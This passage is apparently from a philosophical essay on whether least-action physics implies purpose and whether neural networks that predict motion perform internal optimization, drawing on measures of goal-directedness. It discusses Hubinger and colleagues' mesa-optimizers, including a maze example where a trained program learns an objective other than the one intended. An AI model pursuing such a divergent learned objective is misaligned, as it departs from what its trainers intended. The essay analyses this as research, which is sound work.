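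The philosopher Jonathan Bennett supports the same conclusion with an imaginary lake in the crater of an extinct volcano. Lilies grow just above the waterline and shellfish live just below it. The lake never rises far enough to drown the lilies or falls far enough to expose the shellfish, because a fuller lake has a larger surface and loses more water to evaporation. One could propose a law that the lake does whatever its wildlife needs. Bennett calls such an explanation fraudulent, because a single mechanism covers exactly the same cases.

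McDonough agrees about the lake, but for a different reason. If the lilies and shellfish died, the lake would behave exactly as before, so its behaviour has nothing to do with their survival. McDonough does not accept that a teleological explanation is invalid merely because a mechanical one explains the same thing. Whole-path laws are often easier to work with, do not depend on the choice of coordinates and reveal patterns common to different fields. McDonough offers a hanging chain as a better candidate for teleology. If some of its links are replaced with heavier ones, the chain takes up a new shape in which its centre of gravity is again as low as possible.

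The chain returns to its shape after a disturbance, but the thrown ball does not return to its path. If someone pulls the chain aside, it swings for a while and then settles back, because friction takes away its energy. If a gust of wind pushes the ball off course, it does not go back to its old path or head for the place where it would have been caught. It follows a new path from where it is, and that path has stationary action between its own endpoints.

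The least-action principle and the local laws are also mathematically equivalent, so deriving the principle from the laws does not show which explains the other. The local laws do account for all of the ball's motion, so physics does not need purposes to explain it. Someone could still choose to describe the motion in terms of purposes.

### Feynman's sum over paths

Richard Feynman put the puzzle about foresight vividly, asking whether light smells the nearby paths and checks them against each other. His formulation of quantum mechanics provides a kind of answer. To find the probability that a particle starting at A will arrive at B, one adds up a contribution from every path between them. The contribution of a path with action S is proportional to

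e^(iS/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One can picture each contribution as an arrow of fixed length that points in a direction determined by the action. Where the action changes quickly from one path to the next, the arrows point every which way and cancel out. Where the action is stationary, neighbouring arrows line up and add.

If the thrown ball follows y = a(10t − 5t²), its action exceeds that of the real flight (a = 1) by 33.3(a − 1)². Near the real flight, the peak height must change by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, roughly a hundredth of the width of a proton, before the arrow points the opposite way. Near the flight that peaks at 7.5 metres, a change of 5 × 10⁻³⁵ metres is enough. Almost all of the sum therefore comes from an extremely narrow bundle of paths around the real one, although no step in the calculation selects a path or compares actions.

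In *Causation in science*, Ben-Menahem treats least action, like conservation laws and symmetries, as a constraint that separates the processes a theory allows from those it rules out. Glick quotes her as saying that the quantum account of the principle "completely defeats the teleological interpretation". In Glick's reconstruction, she reasons that the principle follows from the sum over paths in a limiting case, and that because the sum involves no purposes, neither does the principle.

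Glick disputes nearly every step of this argument. The derivation lets ħ shrink to zero, but the real ħ is small and fixed. Any quantum theory has to agree with the classical principle where that principle works, so agreement alone does not show which explains the other. Even if the principle is derivative, it might still reveal real dependence relations. The sum over paths also does not supply a mechanism like that of ripples on a pond, because those paths run through an abstract configuration space and Feynman seems to have used them as a tool for prediction.

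The quantum and classical theories are not on an equal footing, because the quantum theory predicts where the classical principle breaks down, while the classical principle does not predict the quantum theory. Glick is right that the sum over paths leaves open what the paths are, but a missing mechanism is not enough to establish purpose. A physicist can do the same sum from A to any arrival point, and B has no special status among them. The sum is also mathematically equivalent to Schrödinger's equation, which carries the quantum state forward from one moment to the next without reference to an arrival point. So the path integral may not explain the classical principle in the way Ben-Menahem wants, but it shows how stationary action can come about without anything selecting it.

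### Constraints on whole histories

Glick's own proposal keeps the first two premises and drops the third. It uses the philosopher Marc Lange's idea of explanation by constraint. For example, inventors have designed perpetual motion machines with weights, magnets and water wheels. One could find where each design fails, but conservation of energy explains all the failures at once, because it limits what any machine could do, whatever forces it used. This explanation does not describe a cause, and nobody thinks it gives the machines a purpose.

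Glick suggests that least action explains motion in the same way, by limiting which histories are possible. Lange counts a general truth as a constraint rather than a coincidence if it would still hold under different force laws. Glick argues that least action does well on this test because it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to relativity. But Lange remarks that people have more often taken least action for a coincidence.

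If the least-action principle is a constraint, the explanation takes the ball's release and catch as given and accounts for the path between them. It does not explain why the ball ends up in the hand in the way that the goal of buying bread explains why someone walks to a shop. The closest thing to a goal would be the stationary action itself, but that is a property of the whole flight, not a later state, and stationary need not mean best. Glick is willing to let others call a constraint on a whole process teleological in a broad sense, as long as they recognize how much it differs from ordinary cases.

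This proposal is weak where it claims that the principle would hold under different laws. The principle already fails for friction in its strict form, and it rules out almost nothing in the looser form that allows auxiliary variables. A defender could reply that friction is a summary of the motion of many particles, each of which obeys an action principle. The strict form would then constrain fundamental laws, but only as long as physicists keep finding fundamental laws that satisfy it. Glick concedes that the details are difficult.

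### Possible histories and kinds of law

Terekhovich responds to the puzzle about foresight by taking the alternative paths literally. In this account, every history open to a system occurs in a "possible realm" of the world, and these histories combine into the one that people observe. Because the system moves along all the paths, it does not have to choose one or know where it will end. Terekhovich borrows Leibniz's idea that possible things strive to exist in proportion to their "essence", and treats the action as a measure of essence, so the history with the least action becomes actual.

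This picture makes the same predictions as ordinary mechanics, so observation cannot support it over its rivals. It also fits poorly with the quantum theory that inspired it. In Feynman's sum all the arrows have the same length, so a path with low action contributes no more than any other, and the real path stands out only because the arrows of neighbouring paths point in nearly the same direction as its own. Terekhovich admits that the action is sometimes at a maximum and that essence and action cannot be the same thing. The picture also describes possible histories as striving and competing, which brings back some of the purpose it was supposed to remove.

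A different debate concerns what laws of nature are. Katzav (2004), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action*, argues that the principle is incompatible with the view that the world consists of objects and their irreducible dispositions. A disposition is a power to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as salt's power to dissolve in water. According to Katzav, the principle compares values that the action might have had, so the system must have been able to move in other ways, but if dispositions determine the motion, only one way was possible. Brian Ellis replied that obeying the principle is part of the essence of every physical system. Smart and Thébault find this ad hoc, since it invites the question of why the essence is like that. They prefer Alexander Bird's answer that the other paths only need to be logically conceivable. *Dispositions and the Least Action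 Principle* (2022) also defends dispositions, by treating the principle as a framework within which particular interactions take place.

In *On the Metaphysics of Least Action*, Smart and Thébault (2015) compare this view with two others. On a Humean account, laws are just the most economical summary of what happens. The principle is an extremely general regularity, and it explains particular motions the way 52 per cent support among all voters explains a 52 per cent result in an exit poll. On David Armstrong's account, laws are relations between properties, and these relations force things to happen. One such relation would tie being a physical system to having stationary action. But another would tie having mass to gravitational attraction, so two relations would each govern the same motion. Smart and Thébault conclude that all three accounts can accommodate the principle, though Armstrong's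 does so somewhat less easily.

They set teleology aside at the outset, but their comparison of three accounts bears on it. Depending on the account, the principle of least action is a pattern, a relation between properties, or a result of the powers that things have, and none of these is a purpose. Someone who accepts any of the three can therefore accept that least action explains motion without accepting that motion has a purpose.

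### What the positions imply for a computation

The status of the stationary-action principle in physics does not determine how a computer program or trained network predicts where a ball will go. If the principle is a by-product of local laws, a network that had learned only the Euler–Lagrange equation would not be missing any information about the ball's motion, but a program that searches for a path of stationary action would still be carrying out a search. Even if nature did economize on action, as Maupertuis believed, a step-by-step program would predict the ball's path correctly without economizing on anything.

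Leibniz's thin conception of teleology applies to the computer as well as to the ball. If every physical process has a teleological explanation, so does the operation of a chip, whether the chip is running a search, a step-by-step solver or a lookup table. Calling the computation teleological in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish between these methods.

The sum over paths is more relevant to interpreting a network's internals, because it shows that a calculation can involve many alternative paths, and even the action of each, without choosing among them. Researchers who found candidate paths in a network's activations would still have to show that the network compares or improves them, since it might only be adding them up. Even if all of Terekhovich's possible histories were real, a computer could predict the outcome without representing more than one.

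If Glick's proposal is a guide, a network trained on many systems with different forces might develop a component that works the same way for all of them and favours paths with stationary action. On a Humean view, that component would be a compact summary of the training data, while on Armstrong's view or a dispositional one, it would correspond to something that holds in nature by necessity. Neither reading would imply that the network has a goal. The rule against repeated digits in a sudoku similarly applies throughout the grid, including squares a program has not filled yet, and it applies whether the program finds a solution by search or reads one from a stored list.

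## What counts as a goal in a computation

Greydanus's program searches for the ball's path, and a step-by-step solver does not. Whether only the search has a goal depends on what a goal is. On some accounts, a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to predict its behaviour, while on others it must run a particular kind of algorithm. Sceptics doubt that there is any fact about whether a system has a goal apart from how an observer chooses to describe it.

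### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Someone could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer is trying to win and ask which move is best.

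People take the same stance toward nature. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* (2025) quotes the essayist Gwern, who advises readers to treat rivers, planets and light as if they wanted to minimize or maximize some simple quantity, and then to "think like an agent". This lets one guess a river's course on a map without simulating the water. It does not reduce the work of predicting the thrown ball's flight, because calculating it from the launch speed with Newton's law is easier than comparing paths. Dennett's account therefore offers little reason to ascribe a goal to the ball.

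MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on the left or on the right and moves one way or the other. The utility U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that pursues this utility with some degree of competence should choose option d in situation s with probability

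p(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the option and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always heads for the cheese. Among all behaviours that get the cheese equally often, this one is the most random, so the formula assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. With n options, the score for a single decision is

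G = max over β of E[ln p(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second does the same for a random guess.

| The mouse's behaviour | Best-fitting β | G |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Always goes to the cheese | ∞ | 0.69 |
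| Always avoids the cheese | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues accept the result in the last row, even though a mouse that always avoids cheese doesn't seem to be pursuing it, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They mention that the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance. Without that change, reversing the sign of the utility doesn't affect the score, just as reversing the sign of the Lagrangian doesn't affect the ball's motion.

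For a series of decisions, the score adds up the terms and takes into account what each choice makes possible later. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on programs that cross a small grid toward a goal square while avoiding a cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made the moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal, because more ways of moving then do well by chance. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fit the programs' behavior, the score stayed high as the goal grew, because the programs always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal.

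A marble in a bowl can score as high as the mouse, which is a problem for applying the score to physical systems. We can release the marble at rest on the left or right side and treat the direction it rolls as its decision. If the utility is +1 for moving toward the bottom and −1 for moving away, the marble always makes the higher-utility choice and scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues do not consider this case, but they warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. For example, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the range of allowed utility functions is wide enough. They recommend reading the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals.

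The marble scores well because the measure compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing. Dennett asked whether ascribing a goal is useful, and we can predict the marble's motion just as well from gravity. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, addresses this question more directly by comparing the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is "just a device".

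Successful prediction in familiar conditions also may not carry over to new ones. A mouse that follows the colour yellow and a mouse that follows cheese behave alike until someone offers them a lemon. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of their score, which covers only the conditions in which they measured it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a related worry in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* by jbkjr (2021), arguing that the stance is insufficient for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Shah wrote that anyone who equates agency with the intentional stance should conclude "I guess AI risk wasn't actually about agency".

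### Goals as objectives inside an algorithm

The same pattern can come from optimization or from a process with no objective. *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) describes a dispute over the statistical regularities of written text. Benoit Mandelbrot explained them by optimization, while Herbert Simon derived them from a model of constrained random growth without purposes or intentions. Determining whether a pattern came from optimization therefore requires examining the process that produced it.

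*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. An optimizer must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without running any search. The optimizer was the cap's designer, who considered different shapes and chose one that would hold water.

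Hubinger and colleagues call the procedure that trains a neural network the base optimizer. If the trained network itself runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion it uses the mesa-objective. Internal optimization here means a search of this kind. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. In their example, researchers reward a program for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. The program might learn to search for doors or for red things, and a maze with blue doors would show which it had learned.

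"Risks from Learned Optimization" also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is whatever a system appears to optimize. Everything has a behavioural objective, even the bottle cap, whose objective might be "behave exactly as this bottle cap behaves". The marble's high score reflects a behavioural objective of this undemanding kind.

It is not always clear whether a computation explicitly represents an objective. A standard way to compute the square root of 2 is to start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each guess is better than the last, but no line of the program computes how far x² is from 2. One might say that the update rule contains the objective implicitly, or that it contains no objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system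 coherent objectives, but write that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

### Whether a planet wants to minimize its action

Participants in an online discussion of decision theory debated whether this kind of definition also fits ordinary physical objects. Anna Salamon had described an agent as an algorithm that lists the actions it could take, estimates the payoff of each and takes the best. Silas Barta could not see what this excluded. Barta argued that a planet "should" change its velocity as the law of gravitation requires, and that it "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different masses and positions. Another participant answered that a planet doesn't evaluate several choices or predict their consequences. Barta replied that even a pebble embodies the laws of physics, which are a network of facts about what would happen in other circumstances.

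The participants then discussed preference. One of them pointed out that an agent can want something and fail to get it, so watching a planet's orbit can't rule out that the planet wants to be a whale. Barta thought one could rule it out, because physical systems lower their free energy locally and no first step toward becoming a whale would do that. Free energy here is a thermodynamic quantity, and someone doubted in another comment that it applies to orbits at all. The action is a more natural candidate for something a planet might want to minimize, but there were two objections to it.

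One objection is that a physical system shows no preference among different extrema of the action, since it may follow a path of least action in one case and a saddle point in another. The reply was that agents get stuck in local optima too. This reply works when both paths are minima. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill may stop on a minor summit but still prefers higher ground. The reply does not work for a saddle point. A weight that stays at rest on a spring for four seconds has neighbouring paths with lower action and does not take them, whereas the hiker would move to higher ground if it were one step away.

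The other objection was that treating the usual action as the planet's preference is arbitrary, because several different quantities may be stationary for the same orbit. For example, a free body's motion fits both the ½v² and the v⁴ Lagrangian, so it doesn't show which ranking of the alternative paths is correct.

An agent's options also have to be physically possible. A driver chooses how hard to press the pedal, and the laws of motion determine where the car goes. In an action principle, almost all the alternatives break those laws, like the ball that hovers for two seconds. *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* makes a related distinction between the calculus of variations and optimal control, the mathematics of choosing inputs to a system. Suppose the driver is penalized for using fuel, at a rate u² for pedal pressure u, and for ending up far from home. If one varies u as though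 it had no effect on the car's path, only the fuel penalty depends on u, so the best choice appears to be u = 0 and the driver never gets home. Control problems can still be put in variational form by adding the law of motion as a constraint, so the post goes too far when it concludes that they do not fit the usual form. Even with that constraint, the planet has nothing that corresponds to the pedal.

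### Goals as attractors

Arbital's *Teleological Measure and agency* also starts from least action, which it presents as evidence that a teleological point of view is useful. Its idea is that a powerful optimizer pushes the world toward the states it prefers, so one could work out its goals by seeing where the world tends to end up. The essay treats a universe as a set of states that a fixed rule f updates in discrete steps. Each possible state S′ begins with a weight Π(S′), higher for simpler universes. One keeps only the states that contain the optimizer, applies the rule repeatedly, and gives each state S a utility according to how much weight flows into it:

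U(S) = Σ γᵗ Π(S′)

The sum covers every number of steps t and every starting state S′ that reaches S after t steps. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later arrivals less weight so that the sum stays finite.

For example, a universe might have three equally weighted states, a, b and c, where a leads to b, b leads to c, and c leads to itself. With γ = ½, their utilities are 0.33, 0.5 and 1.17. State c is the goal because every state eventually leads there. If c leads back to a instead, each state has exactly one predecessor, and all three utilities are 0.67.

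Frictionless mechanics, like the second universe, can run backward as well as forward. Different states never merge, so it has no attractors. The essay takes least action as its inspiration, yet its measure detects no goals in the systems for which that principle works best. Arbital acknowledges that reversible laws give dull results, and proposes to group similar states and follow the groups instead, as physicists do when they define entropy. The goals then depend on the grouping. The essay also has no method for deciding which states contain a given optimizer, or where the optimizer ends and its surroundings begin. It is openly unfinished, with only a row of question marks for the fifth step of its procedure.

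*The ground of optimization* develops a similar idea without assigning utilities. Its test is whether a wide range of starting arrangements of a closed physical system, such as a building site together with its builders, lead to a much smaller set of final ones. Billiard balls on a table eventually stop rolling, but moving a ball along the way changes where they stop, so the table does not optimize their arrangement. A robot vacuum passes the test because the floor ends up clean wherever the dirt was. A marble settling in a bowl also counts as an optimizing system, but a planet in orbit does not. The test therefore separates two systems that the intentional stance treats much alike, but it still doesn't require any computation.

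### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle goes further and describes physical systems as making inferences. Variational free energy is a quantity from statistics, distinct from the thermodynamic free energy in Barta's argument. Suppose x is a hidden cause, y is an observation, p is a model of how they are related and q is a belief about x. Then

F = ∫ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x, y)] dx

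For a given observation, F is lowest when q is the belief given by Bayes' rule. According to the principle, a system that stays distinct from its surroundings while interacting with them will behave, on average, as if its internal states encoded a belief q and changed to lower F. If the system also acts on its surroundings, one can describe its actions as lowering F by making observations match its expectations.

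A stone half buried in the ground shows how little this description may require. Measure temperatures relative to the ground, and let y be the temperature of the stone's upper surface and μ that of its core. If heat flows equally easily between the core and the surface and between the core and the ground, then in suitable units

dμ/dt = (y − μ) − μ

Now suppose a statistician wants to estimate the air temperature x from the surface temperature y. The model is that x varies around zero with a variance of 1, and that y equals x plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. If q is a bell curve of fixed width centred on μ, then apart from a constant

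F = ½(y − μ)² + ½μ²

Moving μ down the slope of F gives exactly the stone's equation. The core settles at y/2, which is also the statistician's best estimate of the air temperature.

Taken literally, the description implies that the stone infers the weather. The fit also depends on the assumed variances. If the surface tracked the air almost perfectly, the best estimate would be close to y, but the core would still settle at y/2. One could then say that the stone infers badly, or choose a different model in which y/2 is the best estimate. As with Lagrangians, the motion does not determine which description is correct.

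Defenders of the free energy principle can reply that it is a way of describing systems, much like least action, and that it is useful in models of brains, where there is independent evidence about what neurons encode. Critics dispute how many real systems meet its mathematical conditions, and whether it explains anything about those that do. A stone's equation of motion can also be rewritten as inference, so for a trained network we would also want to know whether it represents the quantity it is said to infer and uses that representation.

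### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their objections to behavioural measures begin with the example of a mouse in a corridor. If the corridor contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in no matter which way it moves, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves like one that doesn't care.

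MacDermott and colleagues handle these cases reasonably, because their score is zero whenever the system cannot affect the utility. A zero means the behaviour is no evidence of a goal, which is the right result in a corridor without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is also the highest possible score there, but this is a problem only if one reads the score as a fraction of the maximum.

Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and each further detail gives a slightly different goal. Swapping the cheese for something else can test some of these goals, but there are always more. If there are two mice and each one's best move depends on what the other will do, the model also has to include their reasoning about each other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.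 These problems limit what we can measure in practice, but they do not show that the mice lack goals.

Looking inside the system has other difficulties. Systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on some mechanisms may miss others. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine an astronaut who is heading for the Evening Star and learns from an astronomer that it is Venus. Venus was already the destination, even if nothing in the astronaut's head represented it under that name.

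Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But the "goals" here were just classification tasks, and the probes read raw weights. In a linear network with several layers, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, so networks that compute the same thing can have very different weights. We can therefore infer little from this result about probes on activations, and nothing about interventions.

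A more general reply is that a measurement can depend on a choice of description and still be correct or incorrect. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but after making that choice, one can still get the speed wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard partly allow for this, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. However, they prefer to study behaviour in realistic simulations, without assuming that an internal goal causes it.

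*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It treats motivation as real in some systems but dependent on a kind of computation in which thinking and physical processes are inseparable. If so, simulated agents lack true motivation of their own, and no ordinary computer program has goals, whatever algorithm it runs. Examining a network's activations could not show otherwise. Experiments can still test whether a network compares candidates and selects among them, whichever view of motivation is right.

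### Criteria for goal-directed computation

Four criteria make that narrower question testable:

1. **Represented alternatives.** For a single input, the system encodes more than one candidate output, all at once or one after another.
2. **A represented objective.** It encodes a quantity that ranks the candidates, or a target from which the ranking follows.
3. **Selection by the objective.** The output depends on that ranking, and candidates that score better are more likely to become the output.
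4. **Output that follows a changed objective.** If someone alters the encoded objective and leaves the rest alone, the output shifts to what the new objective favours.

The four criteria together describe internal optimization. For a computation to be goal-directed, its objective must also concern an outcome that the output helps to bring about. Greydanus's program meets the four criteria, since it tries out paths, calculates their action and would settle on a different path given a different Lagrangian. But it isn't goal-directed, because low action is a property of the path it prints rather than an outcome that printing the path helps to bring about.

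| System | Alternatives | Objective | Selection | Follows a changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | No | No | No | Nothing to change |
| Soap film | No | No | No | Nothing to change |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, the set temperature | No | Yes |
| Chess engine with search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated chess player with search | Yes | Yes, the player's | Yes | Yes |

The soap film is harder to classify than the planet. A film stretched between two wire rings settles into a shape with less area than any shape near it, and returns to that shape after a gentle push. It is therefore easy to predict by assuming that it wants a small area, and it counts as an optimizing system by the attractor test. But with rings of 10 centimetres radius held 12 centimetres apart, the connected film has an area of about 700 square centimetres. Two flat discs, one across each ring, would have only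 628, yet the film stays connected unless something breaks it. It responds to the tension at each point, and nothing in it represents the discs or the total area.

A thermostat's setting represents its target. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 22 degrees, the heating stays on until the room reaches 22. The intentional stance predicts this behavior well, and the thermostat also passes the attractor test, because the room returns to the target temperature after someone opens a window. But a simple thermostat only checks whether the room is too cold. It doesn't predict what would happen with the heating on and with it off, so it is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. People who consider feedback enough for a goal will find this too strict. The criteria exclude thermostats because a step-by-step predictor can also contain feedback, and the question is whether trained networks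 do something more.

A search-based chess engine considers moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Reversing the sign of the scores makes the engine play to lose. Its objective concerns positions that its own moves help to reach, so it also meets the further condition for goal-directed computation.

The simulated player is a program that predicts a particular human's next move. Such a program might represent the human's wish to win without searching, for instance by having learned which moves players of that strength make in similar positions, and it would then represent a goal without having one. But it might also predict the human's move by running a search with the human's priorities. Changing those priorities would change the prediction, so the program would meet all four criteria even though its only task is to predict correctly.

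An engine that plays to win and a program that simulates a player may both search for good moves, but the search fits differently into the rest of each program. If the simulated player is tired and about to blunder, an accurate simulation predicts the blunder, whereas the engine avoids it. The distinction weakens if someone plays the predicted moves on a real board, because the simulation then helps to bring about the victories that the simulated player wants. Its computation hasn't changed, but its outputs now lead to outcomes that its search ranks.

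A network that predicts a thrown ball has no such influence, since its prediction doesn't move the ball. It could still be an internal optimizer if it encoded several candidate flights with the action of each and used those actions to select one. One could test for this by exchanging the encoded actions of two candidate flights, which should make such a network switch to the other flight. A network that computes each position from the last has no such values to exchange. Raising the encoded strength of gravity would be a worse test, because it would change the predicted flight in both kinds of network.

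## Why prediction might or might not require optimization inside the model

Training adjusts a motion predictor only to make its predictions more accurate, so there has to be some reason to expect candidate flights and their actions inside it. The best reason is an argument from compression, which one can reconstruct as follows:

1. A variational law is a very short description of how a system moves.
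2. Training favours networks that use short descriptions of their data.
3. To use a variational law, a network has to optimize the quantity in the law.
4. To optimize a quantity is to pursue an end.
5. Therefore, training on such motion tends to produce networks that pursue ends.

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to stating this argument, though they write about programs that choose actions, not programs that predict physics. In their example, a program has to output a path through a long and complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general procedure for solving any maze is short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even when the training data contain only one maze. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so a program that searches has no such advantage. Predicting a thrown ball is like playing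 tic-tac-toe if a simple rule gives the ball's next position.

The forum post *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* reaches a similar conclusion by considering how complex the world is. It argues that an efficient model of a complicated enough world needs many simplified models, and then a general model of how to build and use them, which must include the notion of optimization. But a network can represent optimization without performing it, and a thrown ball is hardly complicated enough for the argument to apply.

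### Short laws and simple networks

The ball's Lagrangian, ½mv² − mgy, and Newton's law for the ball, dv/dt = −g, are both short. For more complicated systems, the Lagrangian can be shorter. Strang and colleagues write the Lagrangian of a double pendulum as a sum of five terms, while its equations of motion are a pair of fractions that each mix terms from both arms. But to predict motion from a Lagrangian, a network also needs a procedure for deriving the motion, which adds to the length of the description.

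*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) reports a suggestion that neural networks generalize well because the problems people care about typically have simple Hamiltonians. If so, physical data have short descriptions. But a Hamiltonian directly gives the rates at which position and momentum change, so its simplicity is no reason to expect a model to compare possible paths.

The evidence that training favours simple functions is reasonably good, but "simple" has several meanings. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who drew a network's weights at random and found that it tended to compute functions with short descriptions. It adds that every predictor has a bias toward simplicity under some measure, so the claim means little unless one specifies the measure. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that the strength of the bias depends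 on design choices such as the activation function, the non-linear step inside each artificial neuron. One also cannot infer the bias just from a network's success on new data. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), nobody has proved that the simplicity of an individual model leads to such success.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for search. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small strongly favours functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It also cites a proof by Jacot that connects small weights with small circuits, meaning circuits with few elementary operations. A loop adds little to the length of a program however often it runs, but in a circuit every pass adds operations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep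 Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem whether training minimizes either of these measures or some other one.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on a model's description length to favour internal optimizers and a penalty on its running time to discourage them. They also expect search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them. A network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers needs separate weights for each round of a search, unless its layers share weights.

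### A step-by-step rule from the action

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that using a variational law requires optimization. To see why, divide the ball's flight into time steps of length Δt and write y(n) for the height after n steps. The velocity during a step is the change in height divided by Δt. For a mass of one kilogram, the action becomes a sum over the steps:

S = Σ [ (y(n+1) − y(n))²/(2Δt) − gΔt·y(n) ]

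Any one height in the middle of the flight affects only the kinetic energy of the steps just before and after it, and one potential-energy term. If the other heights stay fixed, the derivative of the action with respect to y(n) is

∂S/∂y(n) = [y(n) − y(n−1)]/Δt − [y(n+1) − y(n)]/Δt − gΔt

Setting this to zero and solving for the next height gives

y(n+1) = 2y(n) − y(n−1) − gΔt²

With g = 10 and Δt = 0.5, the last term is 2.5. Starting from heights of 0 and 3.75 metres, the rule gives 2 × 3.75 − 0 − 2.5 = 5, then 2 × 5 − 3.75 − 2.5 = 3.75, and then 0, the same flight as before. The derivative of the action with respect to each height between the two ends is zero, so the path satisfies the discretized principle exactly. The calculation produced this path without computing its action or any other path.

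This rule is a discrete Euler–Lagrange equation. *Variational Integrators* (West, 2004) derives such equations by holding both ends of the path fixed, then uses them as recursive rules that need only the first two positions. For other forces, one replaces g with the slope of the potential energy at y(n), as *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (Regis, 2026) does. The rule then only approximates the true motion, but its path still makes the discretized action exactly stationary. The rule works equally well for the weight on a spring after half a cycle, when the path is a saddle point of the action.

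Physicists and astronomers used the rule long before they connected it with the action. In *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (2003), Hairer, Lubich and Wanner trace it to Isaac Newton's *Principia* of 1687, where Newton used it to prove that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Maupertuis announced 57 years later that nature uses as little action as possible. Hairer and colleagues credit MacKay with deriving the rule from a discretized action in 1992.

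A network that predicts the ball this way can be tiny. It needs to multiply the latest height by 2 and the one before by −1, add them, and subtract 2.5, so three adjustable numbers are enough. If the strength of gravity varies from one recording to the next, the network can use three past heights instead of two:

y(n+1) = 3y(n) − 3y(n−1) + y(n−2)

Gravity no longer appears because the acceleration can be calculated from the earlier heights. Training can also reach both rules easily, since every local minimum of a weighted sum's average squared error is a global minimum. An internal search might be much harder to reach, because training works by small improvements and, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For the ball, then, a preference for short descriptions favours the step-by-step rule.

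West also describes a less direct version of the rule, which evaluates the force at a position between y(n) and y(n+1). The unknown height y(n+1) then appears on both sides of the equation, and for most forces a program has to solve for it, often by repeatedly improving a guess. A network that did this would run a small search at every step, but it would be searching for a next position that satisfies the equation, not comparing whole paths.

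### What a search costs

Whole-path optimization can find the ball's flight with the same arithmetic, but must repeat it many times. Suppose a program fixes both ends at zero and starts the three heights between them at zero. If each gradient step lowers the action by moving every height by a quarter of the derivative, the new height is the average of the two neighbouring heights plus 1.25 metres.

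| Gradient steps | Height at 0.5 s | Height at 1 s | Height at 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 3.75 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 3.52 | 4.69 | 3.52 |
| 18 | 3.74 | 4.99 | 3.74 |

Gradient steps bring all three heights within a centimetre of the right answer after 18 steps, or 54 updates of single heights. The step-by-step rule computes three new heights in three updates.

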